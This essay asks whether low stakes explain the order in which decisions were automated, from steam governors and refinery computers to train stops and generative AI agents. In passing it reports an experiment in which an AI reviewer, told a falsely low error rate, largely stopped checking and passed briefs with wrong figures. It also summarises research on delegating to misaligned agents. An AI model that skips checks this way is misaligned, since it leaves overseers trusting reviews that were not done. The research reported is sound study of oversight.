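# Which decisions were automated first, and whether low stakes explain the order

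## The stakes-first principle and its rivals

Decision automation means letting a machine's output take effect without a person choosing it case by case. A thermostat does this when it fires a boiler, and so does a bank's computer when it declines a card payment. People have handed decisions to machines since at least the eighteenth century, when governors regulated the speed of steam engines. Automation later spread to aircraft, stock exchanges and government offices. Since 2023, people have also handed decisions to generative AI, which produces text, images or code from patterns in its training data.

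The stakes-first principle is that people should first give machines the decisions that do little harm when wrong and are easy to check and undo, and keep the rest until the machines have earned more trust. Business researchers, security agencies and AI companies all recommend some form of it. Their recommendations don't show whether decisions actually passed to machines in that order, and several other factors could have produced the same order or a different one.

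### Current versions

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), sorts business decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unclear the answer remains given the data. Risk is how much damage a wrong answer would do, including how hard it would be to reverse. The researchers interviewed 27 executives at nine companies (30 interviews according to the text, 29 according to the figure). They advise companies to automate decisions that are low in both ambiguity and risk. Where the answer is clear but a mistake would do serious damage, they advise automation within guardrails, with people handling exceptions. Where the answer is ambiguous but a mistake would do little damage, they recommend that AI generate options and people choose among them. They recommend that people lead on decisions that are high in both.

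Their running example, the telecommunications company One New Zealand, doesn't fit the scheme well. Choosing which customers should receive a marketing campaign counts as routine, yet marketing staff still review the AI's choice before launch. Acting on a customer's behalf, for instance by upgrading a phone plan, counts as high-risk, yet the company lets AI agents do it within limits because, it says, waiting for a person to answer every question would slow the service. The company therefore involves people less in the riskier decision than in the safer one. This is one company's approved account of itself.

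Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, write for software teams deciding whether to build an AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps. A task should meet most of six criteria:

- nobody can list its steps reliably in advance;
- it depends on messy material such as free text;
- it requires action across several systems;
- someone can observe progress before harm occurs;
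- the team can bound the risk;
- the agent should beat simpler alternatives by a margin fixed beforehand.

Some conditions rule an agent out regardless, among them outcomes that nobody can verify and actions that are irreversible or high-stakes.

The results of the two worked examples are the opposite of what the principle suggests. A hospital discharge agent passes, provided it cuts delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. An agent that comments on programmers' code fails, although its mistakes are harmless and reversible, because a simpler AI tool would do. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own, and may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign a discharge order or change a standing medication order. It is therefore an exception to the principle if we judge the stakes of whole systems, but less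 of one if we judge individual decisions, since the dangerous ones stay with clinicians. The same ambiguity arises whenever someone reports that a computer "runs" a railway or a power station.

AI companies apply the idea to their own products. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave, ties autonomy to "the situation type and level of risk involved" and to accumulated experience. Anthropic also wants the models to treat unrecoverable situations as worse than bad but recoverable ones. Because this version of the rule takes track record into account, a decision too risky for a machine this year may be acceptable later.

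### Stakes, checkability and reversibility

The principle combines three properties. Stakes per decision are the harm done if a single decision is wrong. Checkability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can tell whether the decision was right. Reversibility is how fully and easily someone can undo it.

Stakes, verifiability and reversibility can vary independently. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) list them as separate traits of a task in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind. A checker can confirm a mathematical proof even when the proof matters a great deal, while open-ended research is hard to check even when little depends on it. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not, even if the contents are trivial. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents also lists tolerance for error and reversibility separately, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's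 Agentic AI Framework*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, ranks reversibility above every other criterion because an error that someone can undo is only a setback.

"Low stakes first" and "easy to check first" therefore produce different orders. In *HAIF*, Bara's (2026) framework for teams that work with AI, the machine can get more autonomy on a dangerous task that is easy to check than on a harmless one that is hard to check. Bara scores a task on how well defined it is, how verifiable, how harmful an error would be and how well AI has done it before, then assigns it one of four tiers of autonomy. A well-defined, easily verified task with a mature record reaches the top tier if errors are minor. If errors are severe, it still reaches the second tier, where AI does the work and a person reviews it before delivery. A harmless task that is hard to verify stays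 on the lowest tier, where a person does the work with AI's help. Bara has not tested the scheme in the field, so it suggests what the principle implies but not what organisations do.

Whether a decision counts as low-stakes also depends on whether the stakes are measured before or after safeguards are added. A safeguard is a limit, test, approval step, stop mechanism or right of appeal that reduces the harm of a wrong automated decision. Arora and colleagues' "bounded risk" criterion counts the risk with safeguards in place. Nearly anything that people automated successfully was then low-stakes by the time they automated it, so the principle can never fail. A fair historical test has to score the stakes of a decision without its safeguards and treat the safeguards separately.

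### Advice and description

The stakes-first principle can be read as advice to automate low-stakes decisions first, or as a claim that they were automated first. A well-dated counterexample counts against the historical claim, but organisations that ignore the advice don't show that it is wrong. Either the advice or the historical claim could be right without the other. Low-stakes decisions might have been automated first because they were numerous and dull, even if nobody was following a rule about risk.

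The gap is visible in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together. It tells organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, but its opening lines note that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (2026), on running cloud networks with AI, advises starting with frequent, simple incidents and calls starting with rare, complex ones a common mistake. Bara warns that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward", and Anthropic concedes that a wiser civilisation would develop advanced AI under less commercial pressure. None of these authors measured how often people depart from the rule, but they evidently do not expect people to follow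 it unprompted.

### The rival explanations

Speed is the simplest rival explanation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When there is too little time for review, the only options are to let the machine act alone or not to automate. An airbag controller, for example, has a few hundredths of a second to decide, which is too short for the driver to approve the decision, even though it is irreversible and either choice could lead to injury.

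Volume creates pressure to automate when there are more decisions than the available staff could make, even if each would take a person only a minute. Labour cost is a different pressure, since a firm with enough staff may still want to pay fewer of them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the first pressure mathematically. In its model, when limits on a worker's time and attention make manual work or thorough checking infeasible, the worker delegates more or checks less. The model shows that such limits could drive delegation without any fall in the stakes, but it includes no historical evidence.

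Outcome feedback means recorded results of past decisions that people can use to correct or train a system. A spam filter gets some every time a user clicks "not spam". A court deciding on bail gets less, because it never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

The last rival explanation is that people first automated the decisions they could write down as rules. MIT CISR's ambiguity scale is close to this idea. Arora and colleagues, however, assign tasks with fixed steps to ordinary software and reserve agents for tasks whose steps nobody can list. Even if written rules explain the order of earlier automation, they may explain little about generative AI.

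These explanations are hard to separate because they often apply to the same cases. The frequent, simple incidents in *From Reactive to Autonomous* combine plentiful training data, low-stakes errors and fast iteration, so several explanations fit their early automation equally well. Decisions with only some of these features are more informative. Choosing a colleague's leaving present is low-stakes, and the present can usually be returned, but the choice comes up rarely, follows no rules and yields almost no data. If low stakes were enough to explain the order, this choice would have been automated long before airbag deployment.

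| Explanation | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Among decisions alike in speed, volume and cost, the less harmful pass to machines first | A machine gains authority over a dangerous decision while people still make comparable harmless ones |
| Speed | Machines act alone where people are too slow, and only advise where there is time | Machines take over decisions with hours to spare before those with seconds |
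| Volume | Organisations with millions of cases automate a decision that smaller ones leave to staff | Early automation of decisions that arise a few times a year |
| Labour cost | Adoption comes earlier where wages are higher | Early adoption of systems that cost more to run than the staff they replace |
| Outcome feedback | Takeover follows the build-up of recorded results | Early takeover where nobody recorded results |
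| Written rules | Decisions with a complete manual go first, even dangerous ones | Machines master tasks nobody could specify before tasks with full manuals |

An organisation weighing the cost of errors against the cost of staff would respond to several of these factors at once, so a single case will rarely show which one led it to automate.

### Grades of authority

Automation also comes in degrees. In advisory use, the machine recommends and a person decides, as when a satnav suggests a route. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves, as when a phone suggests a reply and sends it once the user taps it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it, as when a computer installs an update overnight unless its owner postpones it. With full autonomy, nobody can stop the individual decision, as when an airbag inflates.

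*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, uses a finer scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or wants sign-off for something consequential, which the essay recommends for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. An observer can read activity logs and shut the agent off in an emergency. The essay mainly argues that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, since a developer could run the same agent with the same tools at any of the five levels. The order of automation then depends partly on what people permitted, and the date a machine became able to do something may be a poor guide to when people let it.

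Some authors propose explicit ladders of autonomy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sketches one for banks in which the system executes reversible, low-stakes acts alone, people review intermediate acts afterwards and approve those above a threshold beforehand, and the bank excludes certain acts altogether. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (2025), on the automated testing and release of software, bases an AI's level of authority on its track record instead. An AI that only recommends must be right 85% of the time over 30 decisions before it may propose actions for approval. It needs 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions before it may act within narrow bounds. Full authority, with a kill switch, requires 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments.

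Those samples are small. A system that is right 26 times in 30 could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 70% to 96%, and a hundred deployments without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of nearly 3%. That uncertainty may be tolerable where mistakes do little harm, but samples this small are poor evidence about rare disasters. One of the better arguments for the stakes-first principle is therefore that a short trial can settle whether to trust a machine with harmless decisions but not with dangerous ones.

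### One decision and a million

The discussion so far concerns the harm from a single mistake. Aggregate stakes are the harm possible across all the decisions one system makes, including when many go wrong together. One wrongly declined card payment embarrasses a shopper, but a faulty rule that declines every card in the country on a Saturday causes an emergency, even though the stakes of each decision are still low.

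Suppose a system handles a million payments a day and wrongly declines one in a thousand. If the mistakes are independent, roughly 1,000 customers a day have trouble, and that number rarely varies by more than about 60. If the mistakes share a cause, so that the system declines every payment on one day in a thousand, the long-run average is still 1,000 a day, but a million customers have trouble on the bad day. Those mistakes are also harder to reverse, because a clerk can correct one refusal in minutes but no bank employs enough clerks to do that for a million.

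Anthropic says its models should be cautious partly because their errors can be duplicated across conversations, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that a single error could cascade through connected agents. Yet MIT CISR's risk scale and Bara's score for consequences both apply to one wrong decision or output. Small decisions are often made in very large numbers, so a rule of automating them first may start with some of the decisions whose combined stakes are largest.

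### Why "first" is hard to date

Establishing which decisions were automated first requires dates, and each kind of decision has at least four: when a machine that could make it was invented, when the machine was first tried, when it began to be used for advice, and when its output took effect in ordinary operation. These dates can be decades apart, as they were for the automatic landing of aircraft. Comparing the invention date of one system with the date another's output took effect can produce almost any order. The last date is the relevant one for decision automation, and it is usually the worst documented.

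Often no single date marks when a decision was automated. One New Zealand introduces agents to small groups of customers before extending them, and MIT CISR reports only that the company's marketing teams "may" give the AI more autonomy as their confidence grows. Human approval can also become a formality, a danger that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls rubber-stamping. If a clerk approves every recommendation without reading it, the machine is already making the decisions, even though the official procedure still includes human approval.

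Abandoned systems are even harder to trace. Arora and colleagues want teams to file their reasons for rejecting an agent, but organisations seldom publish such files. Information is missing even for systems in use. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which 25 of 30 deployed agents had no disclosed internal safety evaluation. Records of low-stakes systems are probably lost more often, since a missile battery that fires on the wrong aircraft prompts an inquiry, while a shop that drops a stock-ordering program after six months leaves no record. The surviving record may therefore make dangerous decisions seem to have been automated earlier, relative to harmless ones, than they were. Military secrecy has the opposite effect, because it can hide for years the date on which a weapon gained authority to fire.

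## A cost-benefit model of what gets automated

Suppose an organisation automates a decision whenever doing so leaves it better off financially. It will then automate when

n(c + s − dL) > F

Here n is the number of decisions a year, c is the labour cost saved on each, and s is the value of deciding faster. d is the machine's error rate minus the human error rate, so it is negative when the machine makes fewer mistakes. L is the organisation's own loss per error, and F is the yearly cost of building and checking the system.

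Each explanation in the previous section corresponds to a term in this inequality. High stakes raise L, and reversibility lowers it. Checkability lowers F. Volume is n, speed is s and labour cost is c. Written rules and outcome feedback make a system cheaper to build, which lowers F, or more accurate, which lowers d. The stakes-first principle orders decisions only by L and the checking part of F.

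### Two invented cases

The figures in both cases are invented. A university handles 500 travel requests a year. A machine would save $5 of staff time on each request and make no more mistakes than staff do, but faster decisions would bring no benefit. Automation would therefore save $2,500 a year, while the system costs $50,000, so the university leaves the job to people even though the stakes are low. The savings would exceed the cost only if there were more than 10,000 requests a year.

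A card issuer handles 10 million authorisations a year. A machine saves $0.50 on each but makes five more errors per 10,000 decisions, and each error costs the issuer $400. The machine saves $5 million in labour, and its 5,000 extra errors cost $2 million. The net gain of $3 million exceeds the system's cost of $1 million, so the issuer automates. Each error costs far more than a mistaken travel approval, but the issuer can spread the cost of the system over 20,000 times as many decisions.

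Higher volume can outweigh higher stakes only while each error costs the issuer less than $1,000. Above that, the average automated decision would lose money, and extra volume would add to the loss. If each error cost between $800 and $1,000, this issuer would decline to automate, but a larger one would go ahead.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of scale for 420 visual work tasks, such as inspecting vehicles. Individual firms could profitably automate tasks that account for about 11% of the pay for such work. The share rises sharply if one supplier serves every firm and spreads the development cost. But the paper assumes that a machine must match workers' typical error rates, which sets d at zero, and it counts only labour savings. The result supports the role of volume but does not test it against stakes.

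### When higher stakes favour the machine

If the machine errs less often than people, d is negative and a larger L strengthens the case for automation. For example, a hospital group that reads 100,000 scans a year might consider a $2 million system that would save no labour but would make one fewer error per 1,000 scans. If an error costs the group $5,000, the 100 avoided errors are worth $500,000, which is less than the price of the system. The system is worth buying if an error costs $50,000, because the avoided errors are then worth $5 million.

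The stakes-first principle therefore makes most sense when d is positive or unknown. It is often unknown, and trying the machine on harmless cases is a low-risk way to learn about it, provided that performance on those cases predicts performance on dangerous ones.

Few studies measure both the time saved and the added errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed one that did, in which consultants worked on a problem the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got it right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and got it right 60% of the time. Saving 11.5 minutes while adding 24.5 percentage points of error is worthwhile only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes of work to correct. GPT-4 is long out of date and the consultants still made the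 decisions, so this figure has little bearing on current automation. The method is useful because it gives a break-even L without requiring an estimate of the real one.

### Losses that fall on others

L covers only the organisation's own losses, so the calculation leaves out harm to anyone else. Suppose each extra card error costs $1,200 in total, of which the issuer bears $400 and shoppers and shops bear $800. After paying for the system, the issuer still gains $2 million, although the issuer, shoppers and shops together lose $2 million. The issuer would make the same choice even if shoppers and shops lost $8,000 per error. Benefits agencies can face the same incentive when a computer wrongly assigns a debt to a claimant, who must then pay or contest it.

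*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that deploy AI at the risk of a security breach. When part of the damage falls on outsiders, a firm deploys at least as much AI as is best for society, and may deploy more. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm's automation imposes a cost on its rivals, so every firm automates more than the firms would jointly prefer, even if it correctly predicts what the others will do. With the paper's illustrative numbers, competitive firms automate at twice the jointly efficient rate.

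Liability law can move outside losses back into L. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, this works only if someone can trace the harm to whoever caused it, which requires a record linking each decision to the resulting action. The cost-benefit model therefore predicts that some very harmful decisions will be automated early because their victims cannot easily trace the harm or claim compensation for it.

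### Why the last human step is worth the most

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that when one part of a job is sped up, the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole job can get. If a share p of the work becomes N times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times faster, which can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Automating 90% of a process can therefore make it at most ten times faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI-assisted work, with the part that needs human thought as the limit.

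Suppose an insurance claim passes through ten steps, one after another. Each takes a person ten minutes or a machine six seconds.

| Human steps left | Minutes per claim | Claims per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 90.1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 20.8 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 |

Removing any one human step saves the same ten minutes of labour, but the first one removed makes the process 11% faster, while the last makes it almost 11 times faster. In the inequality, c stays the same from step to step while s grows. An insurer that followed the stakes-first principle would probably have kept its most consequential step, such as final approval, until last, when it gains the most from automating that step. Its incentive to abandon the principle therefore grows as it automates the other steps.

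This holds only where faster processing is useful. An insurer that receives five claims an hour gains nothing from being able to process 60. Faster processing may be very valuable in AI companies' research, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the tasks that only people can do as a limit on total research capacity, however much computing power is available.

A firm can also respond to a bottleneck by putting more resources into the human step. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find in *O-Ring Automation* that partial automation can raise workers' income because it makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve smoothly.

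Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain why automation might come in blocks. In their model, AI can run several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result, and the AI starts again if the result is wrong. One example has three steps:

- The first costs 25 units of human time, and AI gets it right 95% of the time.
- The second costs a person 6 units, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time.
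- The third costs a person 8 units, while checking AI's work on it costs 4, and AI gets it right 90% of the time.

If each step is assigned separately, it costs least to give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4. Giving all three to AI costs 15.6, because AI completes the whole sequence in about 26% of attempts and the only cost of each attempt is one check. AI therefore takes over a step at which it usually fails, because assigning that step to a person would interrupt the chain.

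The researchers also compared the model with data on how people use Anthropic's AI, and found that AI does consecutive steps more often than expected by chance. But the model assumes that the only loss from a failed attempt is the effort of checking it. That is reasonable for a draft report but not for a payment or an injection, so the result applies mainly to chains whose middle steps can be undone.

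### The cost of checking

Several economics papers from 2026 treat the cost of checking as the main limit on automation. In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a firm gives a task to AI when computing, human review and correction together cost no more than a person doing the task. If review and correction take as long as the task itself, the firm saves nothing even when computing is free. *The Checking Problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to regulated firms. Automating the extraction of names and amounts from documents saves money even if a person checks every item, but automating work that depends on judgement does not, because checking it takes nearly as long as doing it.

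Review time can sharply limit the speedup from automation. Lijo examined GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, in which experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, the process with GPT-5 can be at most 3.6 times faster than an expert working alone, although OpenAI described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts on these tasks.

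An organisation can avoid that limit by not checking everything. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for when to check. Review pays if the machine's chance of being right is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review, k is the cost of a review and L is the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $2 and leaves an error one time in 1,000. If errors cost $400, review pays whenever the machine is less than 99.4% reliable. If they cost $40, the threshold falls to 94.9%, and if they cost $2 or less, review never pays. The rule is good theoretical support for part of the stakes-first principle, because it implies that a machine of a given reliability will act without review on low-stakes decisions first.

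Higher stakes also lengthen the trial needed before people can safely stop checking a machine's work. In Lijo's main example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to fix it, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below this threshold takes 352 checked drafts without a single error. If a missed error wasted ten times as much time, it would take about 3,600. An office with 500 cases a year would need seven years to collect that many. The card issuer receives them in a little over three hours, although its staff would still have to check them. A common decision can therefore qualify for automation before a rarer one whose errors do less harm.

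How much a reviewer checks depends on what the reviewer believes about the error rate. Lijo tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted error. With the true rate, the model let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it mostly stopped checking, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used only one AI model, with the costs written into its instructions, so it doesn't show how human reviewers behave.

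In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) doubt that expensive checking will hold automation back. In their model, the cost of checking rises with the expert's wage and with the time it takes to learn whether the work was right, and falls with the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but it may take years to find out that a venture investment was bad. Computing power steadily lowers the cost of automating work but not the cost of checking it, so more and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. They expect firms to automate many of these tasks anyway, because firms keep the gains while others carry much of the risk, which makes unchecked deployment "privately rational". Stronger liability would make firms willing to spend more on checking.

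As evidence, Catalini and colleagues note that the first popular generative AI products made chat, images and short code snippets, all of which a person can check in seconds. Most of that output was also low-stakes, so the products' early success fits the stakes-first principle equally well. Catalini and colleagues also assume their cost curves rather than estimate them from data.

Workers may also change suddenly in whether they delegate a task and whether they check the result. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a small improvement in the AI can move a worker straight from doing a task by hand to delegating it, or from checking the AI's work to not checking it. A long period without automation is therefore weak evidence that a decision is far from being automated.

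### Machines with different aims

The inequality treats a machine as a device with an error rate, but a machine may also pursue something other than what its owner wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026), from the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI conference, models a person deciding whether to delegate to an agent that may differ from them in the accuracy of its beliefs, its values, and its reach (the actions available to it). The model assumes that the person and the agent both assign probabilities to outcomes, update them correctly on evidence, and choose whatever has the highest expected value. Herrmann and colleagues accept that real AI systems often don't behave this way.

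Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision, and its conditions are severe. If the person and the agent share the same values, she must defer completely to its expectations, meaning that if she learns the agent expects a payoff of at least some amount, she must expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, the agent must share every preference she has between two options once she learns what it believes and wants.

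Limited delegation only has to be beneficial on average over the decisions likely to come up. The person compares how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well the agent would do on those it would face. In one example, Alice and Bob choose whether to open boxes containing gains or losses. They have identical beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two extra boxes that always contain gains. Alice averages 0.67 per box and Bob 1.90, so Alice should delegate, and she would still do better that way even if Bob kept 1 per box.

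Better information isn't always enough to justify delegating a decision. In another example, Alice averages 2 by opening every box. Bob has a useful clue about the contents, but his preferences make him too eager to open boxes half the time and too cautious the other half. If Alice let him decide, she would average about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

Another example, meant to show that different values can help, doesn't work on its stated figures. Bob's choices would earn Alice at most about $23 on average, but he charges $50, so she would do better to leave the box shut and get zero. The theorems do not depend on this example.

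The paper doesn't propose an order of automation, but it implies that people should hand over one kind of decision at a time, starting where the expected gain is largest. High stakes magnify both the gains and the losses. A dangerous decision could be automated before a harmless one if the machine is much more accurate at it, or can do something no person can, such as firing an airbag in time. These new abilities can also bring worse problems, such as the high-stakes automated negotiations the paper mentions. The paper leaves sequences of decisions to future work, so its model cannot represent a machine that earns trust through a record of good results.

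### The unknown quantities

The real values of d, L and F can't be derived from theory, and small changes in them often change the answer. In the card example, raising the machine's extra errors from five to ten per 10,000 would eliminate the whole gain. Differences that small are hard to measure. If machine and human error rates are both around 20 per 10,000, the issuer would have to check about 61,000 machine decisions and 61,000 human ones to estimate the difference to within five per 10,000. The university has far too few travel requests to do this.

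L depends on whether victims complain, what courts award and how regulators respond, so an organisation may not learn the true value until years after automating. L can rise when many errors occur together, because the organisation may then lose its reputation as well. Organisations usually record F in internal accounts, often mixed with the cost of other projects.

Without independent figures, the inequality can be made to fit any history. If a dangerous decision was automated early, one can always assume that the machine was more accurate or that someone else bore the losses. Testing the model requires evidence for those assumptions other than the fact that the decision was automated. Records often show how many decisions an organisation made, and sometimes what its staff cost. They show d only if someone compared the machine with people on similar cases and knew the right answers.

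## Engineering records: factories, railways and aircraft landing

Some of the earliest decisions that people gave to machines were about how far to open a valve. In a steam engine's governor, two weights spin with the engine. As it speeds up they swing outwards and pull the steam valve partly shut, and as it slows they drop back and open the valve again. This is a feedback loop: a device measures the effect of its last action and uses the measurement to choose the next. The value it aims for is the set point. The simplest controllers make a correction proportional to the error:

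correction = K × (set point − measurement)

K sets how strongly the controller reacts. If a furnace should be at 400°C but is at 390°C, and K is 2% of the fuel valve's travel per degree, the controller opens the valve by an extra 20%. If that is too much, the temperature overshoots, and the controller closes the valve a little.

One wrong correction does little harm, because the next reading shows the error and the next correction undoes it. Individually, these decisions therefore satisfy the stakes-first principle, even in a plant full of explosive gas. Serious harm usually requires repeated errors in the same direction, as when a sensor sticks.

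### Computers in chemical plants

Controllers that worked valves by compressed air became standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries during the 1940s, according to *Taking a Look Back at Control*, Pitt's history for chemical engineers. Saving wages was not the only reason for using them. Pitt reports that in 1951, officials in Asia asked the American designers of a new refinery to leave out most of the automatic controls, so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and turning valves. The officials would have accepted lower quality, but the designers replied that a refinery could no longer run that way. Pitt doesn't name the country or the company. If the story is right, refiners needed automatic control even where labour was cheap.

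At first, computers in these plants only did calculations, and engineers decided what to adjust. On 12 March 1959 the Texas Company, later Texaco, let a computer make the adjustments itself at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The computer, an RW-300, ran a unit that turned propylene into petrol. Every hour it calculated how the process was performing and adjusted 19 settings. It cost $98,000, raised propylene conversion from 80% to 91%, and paid for itself in less than three years. The Computer History Museum's *Computers in Control* also credits it with cutting the cost of replacing catalyst.

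It is unclear why Texaco let the computer change settings itself instead of only advising operators. Speed doesn't explain it, since an operator could have approved 19 changes an hour. The known gains came from better settings rather than fewer staff, and an advisory computer might have produced much of the same gain.

In January 1960 Monsanto began using another RW-300 to control an ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana. These early computers changed the set points of ordinary controllers instead of working the valves directly, so the controllers could keep the plant running if the computer stopped. An engineer who saw the same arrangement in American paper mills recalls being "a bit spooked" by controller knobs that turned on their own (*We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?*, 2011).

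Direct digital control removed that layer, so the computer worked the valves itself. The British company ICI adopted it in 1962 at its soda ash works in Fleetwood, Lancashire, where a Ferranti Argus 200 read 209 inputs and operated 90 valves. The Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* entry describes the system as "said to be" the first of its kind in industry. Monsanto also tried direct digital control in the early 1960s, on part of an ethylene plant at Texas City, using an RW-300 to imitate a purpose-built computer that was not yet available.

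Engineers of the time agreed that such a computer should read flows every second, pressures every five seconds and temperatures every ten. A plant with 200 loops needed about 150 readings a second, or 13 million a day. The computer was replacing other machines rather than staff, who could not have kept up with this work.

Pitt reports that process companies hesitated over direct digital control partly because they feared the main computer would fail. It was adopted more readily in large heating and ventilation systems. That order fits the stakes-first principle, since a failed heating computer leaves an office cold, while a failed plant computer can lose control of 90 valves at once. The companies feared that combined loss rather than the danger of any single valve movement. But they also had a lot of working pneumatic equipment, which gave them less reason to switch whatever the danger.

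The timing also depended on who had computers to sell. *Measurement and Control Basics*, a textbook, traces industrial computer control to a US Air Force contract. In 1954, five years before a computer ran the refinery unit at Port Arthur, a Hughes Aircraft computer adjusted an autopilot's set points in flight. The flights were only a demonstration, while the refinery was in regular production. Ramo-Wooldridge, which had lost the Air Force contract, repackaged its own machine for industry as the RW-300. Stout and Williams (1995), in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control*, add that the idea of computer control was well established by the early 1950s but had to wait for small, reliable computers.

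### Stopping trains

Railways keep trains apart by dividing the track into blocks and normally allowing only one train into each at a time. In a common type of automatic signal, a weak current runs through the rails to a relay that holds the signal at clear. A train's wheels short the circuit, the relay drops, and the signal changes to stop. A cut wire or a dead battery has the same effect. In fail-safe design like this, a machine's likely faults lead to a safe state, which for a train is usually standing still.

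An automatic train stop applies the brakes when the driver passes a stop signal without acting. The Chicago & Eastern Illinois Railway had one in continuous service on 105 miles of double track from November 1914.

In June 1922 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, ordered 49 large railways to install train stops or automatic speed control on at least one passenger division each by January 1925. It cited 26,297 head-on and rear-end collisions that had killed 4,326 people between 1906 and 1921 (*Final Train Control Order Issued by I. C. C*, 1922). The railways answered that the devices were unproven and expensive, and that spending the same money on signals, extra track or level crossings might save more lives.

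The commission noted that railways had installed automatic signals mainly to fit more trains onto existing lines. Train stops offered no such gain, and the railways expected them to slow traffic on busy lines. The savings from avoided accidents were also modest. The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western had paid $367,360 in ten years, or about $37,000 a year, for deaths and injuries in 12 collisions that a train stop might have prevented. One manufacturer estimated maintenance alone at $18,000 a year for a 165-mile division. Damaged trains and freight added to the losses, but a railway that counted only its own costs had little reason to install train stops quickly.

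The commission's evidence came from three railways that already used the devices. In 659,875 operations, inspectors found 15 "false clears", in which the device gave no warning of a real danger. That is one in 44,000 operations, but nearly all of them took place on clear track, where a false clear is impossible. The devices correctly signalled caution or stop 2,998 times, so they missed about one danger in 200. Most of the other 800 or so faults stopped a train unnecessarily. Faults in the safe direction outnumbered dangerous ones by more than 50 to one, which is the aim of fail-safe design.

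The commission chose lines partly by their risk of accident, and it refused to exempt railways that cited a good safety record. This is the opposite of starting where stakes are low, but it makes sense if the machine reduces errors.

The railways also wanted an alert driver to be able to prevent the automatic braking. The commission refused, because human judgement was the "factor which an automatic train-stop device is designed to eliminate". *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* describes a second order, in January 1924, which covered 45 more railways. By the end of that year, however, the commission had restored the driver's override to its specifications and suspended part of the second order, according to *Train Control Progress*. The train stop had gone from full autonomy to a human on the loop within about two years of the first order.

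Later rules depended on speed. A 1947 order, described in *Signaling Order Issued by ICC*, required train stops, train control or continuous signals in the cab wherever trains ran at 80 miles an hour or more. Higher speed gives a driver less time to react and makes a collision worse, so the rule fits both the speed explanation and a policy of automating the most dangerous cases first.

Train-control systems did not always work. Patterson (1943), reporting for the commission, blamed a rear-end collision that injured eleven people near Council Bluffs, Iowa, on a train-control system that did not work as intended and on the failure of staff to obey and enforce operating rules.

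### Shutting down reactors

Physicists divided the work in a similar way at the first nuclear reactor. In Chicago in December 1942, a member of Enrico Fermi's team pulled out the last control rod by hand, while an automatic safety rod would shut the reactor down if radiation passed a limit. On the morning of the experiment, the safety rod shut the reactor down too early because the team had set the limit too low.

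Many later power reactors hold their shutdown rods up with electromagnets, so that a power cut drops them into the core. Automatic shutdown usually depends on a vote among several sensors, so that one faulty sensor neither causes nor prevents it.

### Landing in fog

An aircraft 50 feet above a runway cannot stop where it is. If the autopilot disconnects in fog at that height, the pilot, who cannot see the ground, has a few seconds to take over.

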